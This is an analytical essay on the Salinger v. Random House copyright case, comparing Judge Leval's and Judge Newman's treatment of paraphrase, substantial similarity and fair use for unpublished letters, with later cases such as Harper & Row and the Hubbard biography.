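Another of Newman's examples is much harder to call copying. Salinger suspected that money was "a far greater distraction for the artist than hunger". Hamilton wrote that money was "a serious obstacle to creativity". He dropped the comparison with hunger that made the remark sharp and kept a common opinion. On Leval's stated approach, this looks like the report of an idea. Newman printed it as an example of poor paraphrase and did not say separately that it infringed. If he included it in his totals, he counted at least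 one passage in which Hamilton had taken very little expression.

### The judge's marked copy

In January 1987, Newman was not sure whether Leval had counted paraphrases. Leval had written that Hamilton took protected words "either by brief quotation or paraphrase", which suggested that he had. But Leval had also written that Hamilton reduced the borrowings to fewer than 30 by "eliminating and writing around" most of the quotations. Since 24 of the 59 passages contained direct quotations, Newman suspected these were the "fewer than 30". He decided the answer did not matter, because even if Leval had counted the paraphrases, he had used the wrong standard.

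Random House and Hamilton had evidence that the suspicion was wrong. Leval had marked his copy of the comparison list in five colours: two for quotations and paraphrases that infringed, one for quotations that did not infringe because Salinger was quoting someone else or using a cliché, and two for reports of historical fact and reports of ideas. When Random House and Hamilton sought a rehearing, they asked the appeals court to add this copy to the record.

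Leval first showed the marked copy to both sides on 18 February, three weeks after the appeals court reversed him, and ordered it added to the trial record the same day. On 9 March he withdrew the order because he doubted he had the power to make it while the case was on appeal. The appeals court returned the case to him on 1 April to decide the point, and he restored the order on 23 April.

On 4 May the Second Circuit accepted the exhibit but refused to rehear the case. Newman and Miner acknowledged that it showed Leval had considered the paraphrases, but wrote that it "reinforces our conclusion" that he had misapplied the standard in some instances. Leval had cleared some passages because they contained facts and ideas. In the appeals court's view, those passages also copied Salinger's expressive way of combining them. The judges supported this by again quoting the phrase from *Nutt* about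 association, presentation and combination.

The exhibit made the disagreement much more precise. Leval had given infringing paraphrases their own colour, so the judges had no reason to argue about whether a paraphrase could infringe. They disagreed about the passages in the two colours for fact and idea. Leval would allow Hamilton to take a string of facts, but the appeals court thought the string itself could be Salinger's work.

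The appeals court did not name any passage that Leval had wrongly cleared, although it had his view of every passage. Biographers would have learned far more from one worked example than from another quotation from *Nutt*. The Chaplin, Willkie and Paris passages don't show where the courts disagreed, because Leval had already held that Hamilton copied those. Later readers therefore know the principle on which the courts differed, but cannot see it applied to a disputed passage.

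The May opinion also leaves Newman's totals uncertain. The judges wrote that Leval had been wrong about "some passages", without saying how many, and they did not recalculate the shares they had given in January. Leval may have been right about many of the passages he marked as fact. If so, Hamilton would still have copied the Chaplin scene and the rest of the 30 or so items that Leval had found, but the opinions don't show whether he would still have taken a third of 17 letters.

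### What each method puts at risk

Leval's sorting does a good job of keeping facts available. This matters especially for letters, which may be the only record of where someone was and what they felt about it. Without some way to separate the facts from the wording, a good letter writer would control part of history just by describing it well.

Leval's method was weak because it judged the pieces after removing much of what held them together. A careful paraphraser could exploit this by keeping a passage's order and emphasis while replacing each striking phrase with a plainer one. Every piece would then look like a fact or a commonplace, and the count would fall even though a reader would still recognise the passage. Leval caught the more obvious cases because he counted reworded images, but he had no good way to catch a passage whose charm lay mostly in its order. Counting instances also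 hides their size, as with the Chaplin scene.

Newman's method fixes both problems, but it somewhat limits the freedom to report facts. His threshold for creativity is low enough that most letters by a competent writer would meet it. The sequence of a letter is also often just the sequence of events. If a soldier writes that he landed, marched inland, slept in a barn and woke with a fever, any biographer will tell it in that order, so a court that protected the sequence would in effect be protecting the facts.

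Newman had a limit that could prevent this. Following the Supreme Court's *Harper & Row* decision, he said Hamilton had taken more than was "necessary to disseminate the facts". The test is sensible, and the soldier's biographer would pass it easily. But Newman took only one sentence to apply it to all the passages, and he didn't show how much of Salinger's wording any particular fact required. Four years later, in *Feist*, the Supreme Court described the copyright in a compilation of facts as "thin", which is a reason to be careful when a sequence is mostly facts.

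Time overstated the ruling when it reported that Hamilton could not even describe the letters in a way that caught the spirit of Salinger's writing. Newman objected to Hamilton's use of Salinger's literary devices, and he accepted that a biographer could report that a letter was ironic. But he also wrote that a biographer has no inherent right to copy the "vividness" of a letter, and a publisher could easily read that as a warning against lively description in general.

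In *Toward a Fair Use Standard* (1990), Leval confessed to "some error in *Salinger's* case." He had let the value of the biography as a whole excuse its borrowings, when he should have asked what justified each one. Some had little justification. Hamilton had used "dazzling passages" because they made good reading, and Leval now agreed that at least some of them infringed. He still maintained that most of what Hamilton took was unprotected fact or idea, so he changed his view of what excused the copying but did not adopt Newman's count.

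Leval also continued to think that Newman had undervalued accurate quotation. Like Barnes, he objected that readers of Hamilton's rewritten book had to rely on Hamilton's adjectives for the letters. Hamilton called some of the youthful letters "self-promoting", while a reviewer who had seen them found them "exuberant, self-deprecating and charged with hope". A revealing extract would have let readers judge for themselves.

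This is a good argument for letting biographers quote, but a weak one against measuring by sequence. A few short quotations could have settled the question of Salinger's tone while adding very little to Newman's percentages. The obstacle was a separate part of Newman's reasoning, that unpublished works "normally enjoy complete protection against copying any protected expression". Under that rule, even a small amount of copying is hard to excuse, however a judge counts it.

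## Did the appeals court apply a substantial-similarity test?

The appeals court did not apply the test by name. The words "similar" and "similarity" appear nowhere in Newman's opinion, including the footnotes, or in the short opinion in which Newman and Miner refused a rehearing. While weighing the third fair use factor, the amount taken, Newman compared the texts closely and concluded that Hamilton had infringed, but he never asked how the passages would strike an observer.

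### Where the comparison sits in the opinion

Newman found infringement in a single sentence, writing that in every passage creative enough for protection, "the Hamilton paraphrasing tracks the original so closely as to constitute infringement." He applied this finding to dozens of passages at once and did not explain how closely a paraphrase must track the original to infringe.

It also comes before Newman had finished deciding whether the use was fair, which is odd because a fair use is not an infringement under section 107. He must have meant that the copying would infringe unless fair use excused it. A plaintiff normally establishes that much by proving substantial similarity.

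Leval had separated the question of copying from fair use more clearly than the appeals court did. He first discussed what Hamilton had taken, and said that a judge must compare the passages "to determine the extent and nature of similarity" and to see whether the copied material was protected. He then turned to fair use. He cited *Peter Pan Fabrics v. Martin Weiner* (1960), the source of the ordinary observer test, for the rule that copyright protects only an author's manner of expression, but he didn't apply the test either.

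This is probably partly because Leval had already found about 30 borrowings that would infringe unless fair use excused them, so the parties mostly disputed how much more Hamilton had taken and whether it was fair. The Second Circuit has since separated substantial similarity from fair use more clearly. In *Castle Rock Entertainment, Inc. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc.*, a 1998 case about a *Seinfeld* trivia book, it asked first whether the book was substantially similar to the television series, and then whether the use was fair.

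### Why it matters which question comes first

The plaintiff has to prove substantial similarity and the defendant has to prove fair use, so doubt about a passage can help either side, depending on which issue the court is considering. For example, Hamilton may have taken only the idea from Salinger's remark that money distracts an artist more than hunger. If a judge cannot decide whether he did, Salinger has failed to prove similarity, but the same doubt may count against Hamilton if the judge considers the question under the third fair use factor instead.

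According to Bracha's *Not de Minimis* (2018), a judge can often decide similarity just by reading the two works, and can dismiss a weak claim before the parties spend much money, while fair use may require evidence about markets and purpose. A defendant who wants an early ruling on fair use must also overcome the burden of proof. Bracha values the overlap between the two doctrines because it gives people who build on earlier works two separate protections, one of which is lost when a court merges the doctrines.

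The burden of proof probably made little difference to Hamilton, because the letters and the book were both in evidence and the judges disagreed about a legal standard, which the burden does not settle. The greater risk is that publishers will conclude from the opinion that they must justify every paraphrase as fair use, when the author first has to prove that the paraphrase took protected expression.

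Courts also measure the amount copied differently for the two questions. Newman explained this ten years later in the Second Circuit's *Ringgold v. Black Entertainment Television, Inc.* (1997). A television comedy had used a poster of Faith Ringgold's painted quilt to decorate a church hall, and parts of it were visible in nine shots totalling just under 27 seconds. The trial judge had ruled for the broadcasters on fair use. Newman first considered whether they had copied enough to infringe at all. He decided they had, partly because an "average lay observer" could make out Ringgold's colourful style.

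Newman wrote that similarity is a threshold, whereas the third fair use factor is a continuum with no cut-off. If the copying falls below the threshold, he wrote, a court should reject the claim without working through an elaborate fair use analysis. This is good advice, but he had not addressed similarity first in *Salinger*.

### One letter or the whole correspondence

The third factor compares the amount taken with "the copyrighted work as a whole". Newman treated each letter as a separate work, while Leval's figure of 0.8% to 2% for direct quotation used the whole correspondence as its base. The choice makes a large difference when the works are short. Suppose a writer left four letters, and a biographer closely paraphrased 80 words from them:

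| Work | Length in words | Words taken | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| Second letter | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Third letter | 600 | 0 | 0% |
| Fourth letter | 950 | 0 | 0% |
| All four as one work | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |

The biographer has taken a third of one letter and a tenth of another, or 4% of the correspondence.

Salinger's letters were probably short enough for this to matter. Leval's figures of 200 to 300 quoted words, or 0.8% to 2% of the correspondence, imply a total of 10,000 to 37,500 words. If he meant the 79 registered letters, they averaged between about 130 and 475 words each. A tenth of a letter that long is a sentence or two. The Chaplin joke alone would be about 15% to 55% of an average letter.

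But Newman's conclusion does not depend entirely on the letters being short. He found that Hamilton had used at least a third of 17 letters and at least a tenth of 42, which must include the 17 because there were only 44 in all. If the letters were equally long, that adds up to at least eight whole letters, or about 19% of the 44 Hamilton used and 10% of the 79 Salinger registered. The true share could be lower if Hamilton took least from the longest letters, and Newman's count included some facts. Still, on his figures, the copying would not have been trivial even if the letters were treated as one work.

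*Copyright's Framing Problem* (Kaminski and Rub, 2017) shows how common this difficulty is. The Copyright Act never defines a "work", and most courts "zoom in" on a part or "zoom out" to the whole without noticing that they have made a choice. The Second Circuit has done both. In 1994 it treated each article in a scientific journal as a whole work, but in 2004 it compared material from a 17-page module with the 265-page manual that contained it. The Ninth Circuit once treated a single page of a 154-page magazine as the whole work.

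When courts give reasons, Kaminski and Rub find that they consider whether the part could have its own copyright, what the author intended, how the owner registered it and whether it has a market. Newman gave no reason for treating each letter as a separate work, but the first two factors support him. Each letter was long enough to protect, and Salinger wrote it as a complete message to one person. Registration is less clear, since Newman mentions that "the copyright registration" lists letters to Elizabeth Murray. The market counts against him, because a publisher would sell the letters as a collection.

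Newman switched to the collection for the fourth factor, market effect. He considered readers who might buy a published volume, and he cited an estimate that the letters were together worth more than $500,000. Kaminski and Rub see some benefit in using the same frame for both factors, because otherwise a plaintiff can use whichever one helps more. A court that used the collection for both would have found smaller shares under the third factor, while one that used single letters would have had to ask whether anyone would pay to publish just one.

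Fixed percentages also work badly for very short texts. Leval later gave the example of a loan shark's note threatening to break a debtor's arms. A historian can hardly quote any of it without taking most of it. Some texts are too small to be works. Hughes (2005) argues in *Size Matters (Or Should) in Copyright Law* that this, more than any lack of originality, is why single words and short phrases have no copyright of their own. On that view, Salinger could claim copyright only in the letter containing his one-line joke about Willkie, not in the joke as a separate work.

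### How much copying is too little to matter?

Leval left this question open and put it in two ways. In one place he asked whether the borrowings were too insignificant "to justify a cause of action", which would mean Salinger had no claim. In another he asked whether they were too insignificant to justify an injunction, which might still have let Salinger seek damages. His remark that Hamilton would probably win was about the injunction.

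Lawyers call copying of this kind *de minimis*, from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. In *Ringgold*, the Second Circuit separated three uses of the term:

- a violation too trivial for any court to bother with, such as a photocopied cartoon on a refrigerator;
- copying that falls below the threshold for substantial similarity;
- a small amount taken under the third fair use factor, where Newman thought the term did not belong.

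A commercial biography is not much like the refrigerator cartoon, so Hamilton's best argument would have been that he stayed below the similarity threshold. A New York court had given this argument some support when it suggested, in a dispute over a Hemingway biography, that any infringement was *de minimis* because the book did not quote the letters directly. Newman's view that paraphrase counts as much as quotation makes that argument hard to sustain. But he also wrote that a biographer who copies "more than minimal amounts" of unpublished expression deserves an injunction, which implies that minimal amounts are safe, though he gave no figure.

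Other courts have not settled on a substantial-similarity test either. Bracha describes an appeals court that excused the use of a sentence and a half from a book out of print for thirty years. Another court refused to dismiss a claim over three sentences in a tobacco company's pamphlet.

Bracha's main concern is with cases, especially in the Ninth Circuit, that treat copying as too small to infringe only if an average audience would not recognise it. Hamilton would have trouble meeting that test, because anyone who knew Salinger's letter would recognise the Willkie joke in the biography, although it is only one sentence. Bracha wants courts to require more than recognisable copying, so that the similarity test leaves later writers room to borrow. A judge who took that approach could reasonably excuse the Willkie joke if it were the only borrowing from its letter, but would find it harder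 to excuse the whole Chaplin scene.

Whether the copying was substantial also depends on whether the letters count as separate works or as one. If each letter is a separate work, a trivial borrowing from one stays trivial even if Hamilton also borrowed from others. If the letters are one work, the borrowings add up, but they make up a smaller share of a longer text. Newman measured each letter separately and then described all the copying together as "a very substantial appropriation". He did not ask whether the borrowing from any particular letter was too small to infringe.

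### Would an observer test have given the same result?

Judge Newman could have applied the ordinary observer test in 1987. The Second Circuit did not adopt the "more discerning observer" test until 1991, in a case about fabric patterns.

An ordinary observer who compared the whole biography with a single letter would see little resemblance, so the test has to be applied passage by passage. Even then it fits awkwardly, because it depends on whether the observer would regard the two works' aesthetic appeal as the same. Hamilton's version of the Chaplin scene is laboured beside Salinger's, which is funny and quick, and Judge Newman complained about "how inadequately" Hamilton had rendered the letters. Hamilton could have argued that an observer would notice the difference in quality at once. But both versions include the cane and the rat, and most readers would surely recognise the same joke.

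The more discerning test gives a clearer result for the Chaplin passage. If the judge sets aside the real people and their marriage, he is left with a scene that Salinger invented and Hamilton followed closely. The result should be the same for most of the borrowings Leval had already found.

The tests are more likely to give different results for passages that are mostly fact. Leval later imagined a letter in which a man tells a college friend that he married Lynn Jones of San Francisco in July, rented a beach house in Malibu and spends most of his free time sunbathing. In Leval's example, a biographer reports this in almost the same words. An ordinary observer would find the sentences nearly identical, but a more discerning observer would set aside the facts and find almost nothing left to protect. Leval thought the biographer was entitled to use those words, and said many of Salinger's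 complaints were of this kind.

Newman's method could support either result on the Malibu letter, because he let biographers report facts but protected even slightly creative sequences of them. The more discerning test also covers an author's original arrangement, so it might still protect some of the passages that Newman added to Leval's count, but he would have had to explain what was original about each arrangement. Under that test the court would probably still have found infringement, but perhaps in far fewer passages, and the injunction would then have depended more heavily on fair use.

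### How good a precedent is it on similarity?

Commentators have mostly argued about how the decision affected fair use and unpublished writing, and the U.S. Copyright Office summarizes it as a fair use case. Later courts have used it more broadly. According to the legal database vLex, the Sixth Circuit cited the opinion in *Acuff-Rose Music v. Campbell* when discussing how much of a song a parody had taken. The court in *Estate of Smith v. Cash Money Records* quoted Newman's point that a passage does not lose protection because it contains an ordinary phrase.

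The best argument for treating *Salinger* as a similarity precedent is that Newman took most of the steps the test requires. He separated ideas from expression, compared all 59 passages with the letters and decided that the paraphrases were close enough to infringe. On paraphrase, he cited infringement cases such as *Nichols* and *Nutt*. He also cited the section of *Nimmer on Copyright*, the leading treatise, that he later cited in *Ringgold* on substantial similarity. His finding on the paraphrases was also necessary to the result, because Hamilton needed a fair use defence only if he had copied protected expression.

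The argument against finding such a test in the opinion is that it offers no usable standard for closeness. "Tracks the original so closely" states a conclusion, and Newman applied it to nearly every passage without explaining which features made each paraphrase too close. The opinion therefore gives little guidance on a looser paraphrase, such as one that keeps the order of a passage but drops half its images.

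O'Neill (2013), in *Copyright Law and the Management of J.D. Salinger's Literary Estate*, goes further, arguing that Salinger's lawyers used his well-known wish for privacy to strengthen "marginal claims of copyright infringement". The criticism seems too harsh for the Chaplin scene, which even Leval counted as copying. Newman also mentions Salinger's dislike of publicity only as background. The criticism is more plausible for the fact-heavy passages, since Newman never explains in the opinion what expression Hamilton took from them.

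Others besides Newman have blurred these questions. While Congress was considering the bill that became the 1976 Act, a law review comment, *Copyright Fair Use*, called substantial similarity "equally amorphous" and proposed a way to separate it from fair use. More recently, *Reframing Similarity Analysis in Copyright* criticizes courts for still disagreeing on whether to measure similarity against the original work or the accused one. Newman used both, measuring Hamilton's borrowings first as a share of each letter and then by the number of pages in the biography on which they appeared.

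*Salinger* is therefore strong authority that a close paraphrase can take protected expression, even when that expression is built partly from facts and ordinary phrases. It is much weaker authority on how close the paraphrase must be, and a court deciding that question still needs a similarity test from another case.

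## Why was the biography not fair use?

Once the appeals court found that Hamilton had copied protected expression, he and Random House could win only by showing fair use. Newman rejected the defence mainly because Salinger had never published the letters and because Hamilton had copied so much of them. On the first point, Newman followed the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), which concerned an unpublished manuscript.

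### President Ford's memoirs

In 1977 former President Gerald Ford agreed to write his memoirs for Harper & Row and Reader's Digest. When the book was nearly finished, the publishers sold *Time* the right to print a 7,500-word excerpt from Ford's account of pardoning Richard Nixon before the book came out. *Time* agreed to pay $12,500 at once and another $12,500 on publication.

Two or three weeks before *Time*'s article was due, someone secretly brought the manuscript to Victor Navasky, the editor of the political magazine *The Nation*. Navasky knew he had no permission to use it and had to return it quickly. He put together a 2,250-word article from the manuscript, adding no research or commentary of his own, and published it on 3 April 1979. He copied between 300 and 400 words of it word for word. *Time* then dropped its article and refused to pay the second $12,500.

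The trial court awarded the publishers that sum. The Second Circuit reversed, holding that the article was fair use, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that "under ordinary circumstances" an author's right to control a work's first public appearance outweighs a claim of fair use. Courts had traditionally justified fair use by assuming that authors who publish a work consent to reasonable uses of it, and an author who withholds a manuscript has given no such consent. Only one person can publish a work first, so an author who must share that right loses most of its value. *The Nation* argued that Ford's words were themselves news, but O'Connor answered that this entitled the magazine only to the facts.

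O'Connor did not rule out fair use of unpublished writing. She called unpublished status a "key, though not necessarily determinative, factor" and considered all four statutory factors. She said little about which circumstances would not be ordinary, except that an author who had performed or circulated a work might in effect have released it.

In *Harper & Row*, Justice O'Connor also ruled only on word-for-word quotation. She wrote that the law was "currently unsettled" on how facts combine with an author's own contributions to form protected expression, and she contrasted *Wainwright*, the case about brokers' reports, with *Hoehling*, the *Hindenburg* case. Newman could therefore use *Harper & Row* to decide when a court may excuse copying, but the Supreme Court had left open how much of a paraphrase counts as copying. He relied on *Wainwright* to answer that question and protect Salinger's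 sequences of thought.

### Letters that nobody was about to publish

Ford's memoirs were weeks from publication, while Salinger hoped that nobody would ever print his letters. Leval rejected the extreme conclusions that lawyers on each side drew from this kind of difference. Salinger's lawyers argued that nobody can make fair use of unpublished writing, and Random House's argued that an owner who does not intend to publish cannot enforce the right of first publication. The 1976 Act makes that right subject to fair use, but copyright also lets a writer suppress a poor draft forever. Newman agreed that fair use of unpublished work was possible in principle.

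The judges disagreed about how far *Harper & Row* applied to a biography. Leval thought it was easy to distinguish, because *The Nation* had published before the copyright owner, taken the heart of the book and cost the publishers a sale. He would allow fair use of unpublished writing "sparingly", after asking whether the use harmed the author's control over his reputation and over how readers first encountered his work. He thought a few borrowed phrases would not make readers feel they had read Salinger's letters, or let them judge him as a writer.

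Newman accepted that Hamilton was not trying to publish the letters before Salinger could, but he applied the rule anyway. He read *Harper & Row* as emphasizing that unpublished letters "normally enjoy insulation from fair use copying". The passage he cited does not fully support that reading. *The Nation* had argued that unpublished status mattered only for letters and other confidential writings, and O'Connor replied that it mattered for forthcoming books too. She assumed that letters deserved protection, but she had no reason to decide how much.

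The two judges weighed the four factors as follows:

| Factor | Leval | Newman |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For Hamilton | For Hamilton, but with no special latitude |
| Nature of the work | Important, but no separate finding | Heavily for Salinger |
| Amount taken | For Hamilton | Heavily for Salinger |
| Effect on the market | For Hamilton | Slightly for Salinger |

### The biographer's dilemma

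Both judges regarded the biography as serious research. Neither counted Hamilton's hope of making money against him, and Leval wrote that fair use should not depend on "sackcloth and missionary zeal".

But Leval thought that biographers also needed some latitude when working from letters. In his view, a biographer who quoted or closely paraphrased them risked an injunction that would destroy the book, while moving away from their wording sacrificed accuracy and vividness. His example was Salinger's complaint that anyone who had briefly taught English, or worked for "a good upholsterer", felt qualified to edit a short story anthology. Leval thought this told readers much more about Salinger than a statement that he resented unqualified editors.

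Newman replied that biographers can avoid the dilemma by reporting only the facts, which they are unlikely to distort by using their own words. A biographer who also wants to copy the expression faces "an unpleasant choice" and is not entitled to avoid it, because copyright protects the vividness of that expression.

Hamilton's testimony made this reply easier. At his deposition, Salinger's lawyers asked him why he had copied a stylistic device from one of the letters, and he said he had wanted to show that Salinger was being ironic. When they asked whether he could have just said so, he answered that this would make "a pedestrian sentence I didn't wish to put my name to". Newman wrote that a biographer may often have to settle for pedestrian sentences. He noted that Hamilton had defended his version of the Willkie joke in the same way, so the answer was not a careless remark.

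Navasky had given similar evidence in the Ford case. He testified that a plain summary could not convey the "absolute certainty" with which Ford expressed himself, and O'Connor took this as proof that Navasky had wanted Ford's distinctive expression. But Navasky's reason was better than Hamilton's. How certain Ford sounded is a fact about Ford, and Ford's words are the best evidence of it. In the answers Newman quoted, Hamilton was mostly worried about his own prose.

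Newman's reply is stronger against Hamilton than against Leval. Newman assumed that a writer can always separate a fact from the words that convey it, but O'Connor had conceded that this is not always so. She thought some of *The Nation*'s shorter quotations, such as the description of the White House tapes as the "smoking gun", were arguably necessary because the words might be inseparable from the idea. Newman quoted her conclusion that *The Nation* had taken more than it needed to report the facts, but left out the concession just before it.

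Leval later gave a harder hypothetical, in which a political candidate has written a private letter demeaning a racial group. The wording itself is newsworthy, and a reporter who may only describe it has to ask readers to trust the description. Leval added that judges quote a contract's terms when interpreting it, because paraphrasing them would sacrifice clarity.

Few of Salinger's disputed passages present that problem. Many are jokes, and Hamilton wanted the words mostly because they were funny. But one of his paraphrases does show the dilemma. An editor had rejected one of Salinger's stories while praising its "competent handling", and Salinger wrote: "Like saying, She's a beautiful girl, except for her face." Hamilton's version asks how a girl would feel if someone called her stunning but told her that "facially there was something not quite right about her". By keeping the comparison,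 he still copied the joke, but he ruined its timing. A short quotation would have given readers a truer idea of Salinger and taken hardly any more from him. Under Newman's approach, Hamilton could have reported only that Salinger found the editor's praise insulting.

### Two readings of "narrower"

In considering the nature of the work, Newman had to interpret O'Connor's statement that the scope of fair use is "narrower" for unpublished works. He thought it could mean either that courts might allow a copier to take less from an unpublished work or that they might excuse copying from unpublished works less often.

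Suppose a historian could fairly quote six lines from a published letter to prove a point. If the letter were unpublished, she might be allowed to quote two lines under the first reading, and probably none under the second unless the case was exceptional.

Newman admitted that the first reading had some support. O'Connor had written that a reviewer might fairly use even "substantial quotations" from a published work, but that the author's control of first publication weighed against "such use" before release. But Newman chose the second reading because of the "tenor" of the Supreme Court's whole discussion. He concluded that unpublished expression is normally completely protected, a rule Congress qualified in 1992.

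Both readings have a basis in *Harper & Row*. The first fits O'Connor's statement that unpublished status does not always decide the case, and the second fits her sentence about ordinary circumstances. Under the first, a court deciding how much a biographer may take has to consider what the biographer needed, and a good reason can justify a short quotation. Under the second, a biographer may normally take nothing, so the reason hardly matters. Newman left room for "special circumstances" but gave no example.

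He also held that the letters remained unpublished even though researchers could read them in three libraries, because the libraries required readers to respect copyright.

Newman complained that Leval had given this factor "no explicit consideration". That is only partly fair, because although Leval made no separate finding on the nature of the work, he discussed its unpublished status at length. He concluded that the biography left Salinger's control over first publication intact, so he gave that interest no further weight.

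In his 1990 article, Leval proposed a different test, which asks mainly whether the author wrote the work for publication. Copyright exists to encourage people to write books, he argued, and nobody needs that encouragement to write a love letter or a shopping list. But he acknowledged that professional writers use private letters to try out images and phrases that they may publish later. Salinger's letters to Burnett, his former teacher and editor, look much like letters of that kind. This factor might therefore have favoured Salinger even under Leval's test, although less heavily than Newman thought.

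### Did Hamilton's conduct matter?

Salinger also argued that Hamilton had forfeited fair use by ignoring the library agreements. *Harper & Row* gave him some support, because O'Connor wrote there that fair use presupposes good faith and counted Navasky's knowing use of a stolen manuscript against *The Nation*. Leval called this the only point on which Hamilton's position was "less than wholly persuasive", but he thought even a cavalier attitude to permissions could not justify stopping a book that copied so little. Newman did not rely on the agreements when he weighed fair use. Leval later decided that good faith should play no part in the defence, because copyright is not a privilege "reserved for the well-behaved".

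### Readers who might not buy the letters

Newman found that the third factor, the amount taken, weighed heavily in Salinger's favor, while Leval found that it favored Hamilton. They counted different amounts of copying, which also explains most of their disagreement about market effect, the fourth factor and the one O'Connor had called most important.

Salinger had said that he would not publish the letters in his lifetime. Neither judge thought this settled the question, because the statute refers to the potential market. Newman wrote that Salinger "has the right to change his mind". Salinger's literary agent estimated that the letters were worth $500,000. That figure shows that Salinger had something to lose, but not how much he would lose because of the biography, and neither opinion contains an estimate of the loss.

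Leval distinguished people who might buy a volume of the letters to read Salinger's writing from those who might buy it for information about his early life. A biography could completely satisfy the second group by reporting facts, which Salinger did not own. Leval compared this to a hostile review, which may ruin a book's sales without infringing its copyright. The loss that counts against fair use comes from readers who skip the original because they feel they have already read it.

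Suppose 1,000 people would have bought the letters, 600 for the prose and 400 for the facts. After reading the biography, 15 of the first group and 200 of the second decide not to buy them. Salinger loses 215 sales, but Leval would count only the 15 from the first group.

Leval cited Justice William Brennan's dissent in *Harper & Row* for this approach. The majority also treated the taking of expression as the relevant cause of loss, but it made the owner's case easier to prove. The Second Circuit had been unsure whether *Time* cancelled because of Ford's words or the facts *The Nation* revealed. O'Connor held that once the owner shows a reasonably probable link between the infringement and lost revenue, the copier must prove that the loss would have happened anyway. A biographer would struggle to prove this, since many buyers want both the prose and the facts. But Salinger had not yet lost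 any revenue, so it is unclear whether the burden would have shifted to Hamilton.

Newman agreed that the biography would not replace the letters and that most potential buyers would still want them. But he thought it would probably reduce the letters' sales somewhat, because Hamilton had copied almost all of the most interesting passages, including Salinger's insights about writing.

He put much of the blame on the phrases Hamilton used to introduce his paraphrases, such as "he wrote", "said Salinger" and "Salinger declares". Some readers would believe they had read Salinger's words, or a version close enough to make the originals less interesting. In the Chaplin passage, for example, Hamilton writes that Salinger "goes on to say he's sorry" for Oona, and a reader could easily mistake the description of her that follows for Salinger's words.

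The argument is plausible but somewhat odd. Newman thought that few readers would pass up the letters if they knew how badly Hamilton had rendered them, so the lost sales depend on readers mistaking a poor paraphrase for Salinger's own words. Newman cited no evidence about how readers respond to such phrases, and someone who liked the Chaplin scene even in Hamilton's version might be more eager to read the original.

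Biographers also have good reason to say whose thoughts they are reporting. If Hamilton had removed "Salinger wrote", he would have presented Salinger's jokes as his own. The phrase is harmless in a sentence like "Salinger wrote that he was ill", but it misleads when it introduces a close paraphrase that readers may take for Salinger's own words. In a footnote, Newman called it "fairly arguable" that using such phrases in this way counts substantially against fairness in general, apart from any lost sales.

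The judges differed mainly over how much Hamilton had copied, and they used almost the same test for market harm. Leval wrote that fair use would be hard to defend if an "appreciable number" of Salinger's readers skipped the letters because they felt they had already read them. Newman expected an "appreciable number" of people to get that impression, yet he weighed market harm only "slightly" in Salinger's favor. Under Leval's test, Newman's finding would have counted strongly against Hamilton.

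### What if Salinger had published the letters?

If the letters had already been published, the presumption in favour of first publication would not have applied, and Salinger would have lost most of his advantage on the second factor. Leval, by then a Second Circuit judge, explained in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2015) that this factor rarely matters for published texts. Google had scanned whole books so that users could search them and see short extracts. The authors who sued had written factual books, but Leval said he would have reached the same view if they had written fiction. He also rejected the idea that anyone may copy freely from a text because it is factual.

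Hamilton could also have quoted more safely, which would have eased the biographer's dilemma. Leval observed in the Google case that people who test or rely on factual writing may need to quote it, since rewording can "unwittingly alter the facts". Newman had thought such distortion unlikely. But Newman's objection to borrowing literary devices applies whether or not a text is published. He directed it at biographers and "any other copier" of copyrighted expression.

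The amount taken and the market effect matter for any text. In *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.*, Leval explained that they are connected, because a copy that takes more of a work, or its most important parts, is more likely to replace it. The choice of passages can matter as much as the share. The plaintiffs' researchers in that case searched for weeks and recovered less than 16 percent of any book, mostly in scattered extracts of about an eighth of a page. Leval found that these extracts were no real substitute for buying the book. By Newman's count, Hamilton took at least a tenth of almost every letter he used, which is not obviously a larger share. But Hamilton chose the best passages and retold them as continuous prose, so his readers had more reason to feel that they had read the letters.

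Newman suggested that publication might not have saved Hamilton. He wrote that he and Miner "seriously doubt" whether even a critic reviewing a published collection could justify so much copying. This was an aside, not a ruling, and it depends on his count of what Hamilton took. If the letters had been published, Hamilton's purpose would have counted in his favour, while the large amount of copying and a slight effect on the market would have counted against him. He would probably have won if Leval's smaller count was closer to the truth, but probably still have lost if Newman's was, at least over set pieces like the Chaplin scene, which he had used mainly because they were entertaining.

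## How much of the ruling on unpublished writings and injunctions is still law?

Two of Newman's statements are no longer reliable guides to US law: that unpublished works "normally enjoy complete protection", and that a biographer who copies more than minimal amounts of them "deserves to be enjoined". The Second Circuit extended both in 1989, then ruled for a biographer in 1991. Congress amended the fair use statute in 1992, and in 2010, in another case brought by Salinger, the court stopped granting injunctions almost automatically in copyright cases. An author's decision not to publish still counts against someone who copies the work, but it rarely decides a case by itself.

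### The Hubbard biography

L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of the Church of Scientology, died in 1986. Russell Miller's biography, *Bare-Faced Messiah*, compared the church's stories about him with the records. According to one church publication, for example, the young Hubbard had spent four years travelling in Asia, but Miller wrote that he had toured China for two months with his parents. Miller quoted heavily from Hubbard's letters and teenage diaries. New Era Publications, a Danish company that held the copyrights under licence, sued the American publisher, Henry Holt, in May 1988.

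The case went to Leval. New Era complained of 132 passages from unpublished writings, 73 of them from the Asian diaries. Leval thought Miller had a much better defence than Hamilton, who had often used Salinger's words to enliven his own prose. Miller mostly quoted Hubbard to prove points about him, such as that he lied, boasted or held bigoted views.

One diary entry, for instance, is a joke about China that uses a racial slur. It matters to a biographer because Hubbard wrote it, not because of any information about China. Leval thought it would be "preposterous" to make Miller say only that Hubbard had used a vulgar epithet, because readers could reasonably ask to see the words and judge for themselves.

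In *New Era Publications International, ApS v. Henry Holt and Company, Inc* (S.D.N.Y. 1988), Leval also imagined a bestselling author whom reviewers praise for elegant diction. A critic believes the author's editor supplied the elegance, and quotes the clumsy, ungrammatical manuscript to prove it. If fair use never covered unpublished writing, the author could use copyright to suppress the evidence.

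Leval's distinction makes the right to quote depend on the need to quote, but it can be hard to apply. For example, a biographer could justify quoting any good joke as evidence of the subject's wit. Leval allowed Miller to quote eight passages from Hubbard's early story drafts to show how Hubbard wrote as a teenager, which is close to what Hamilton had done with Salinger.

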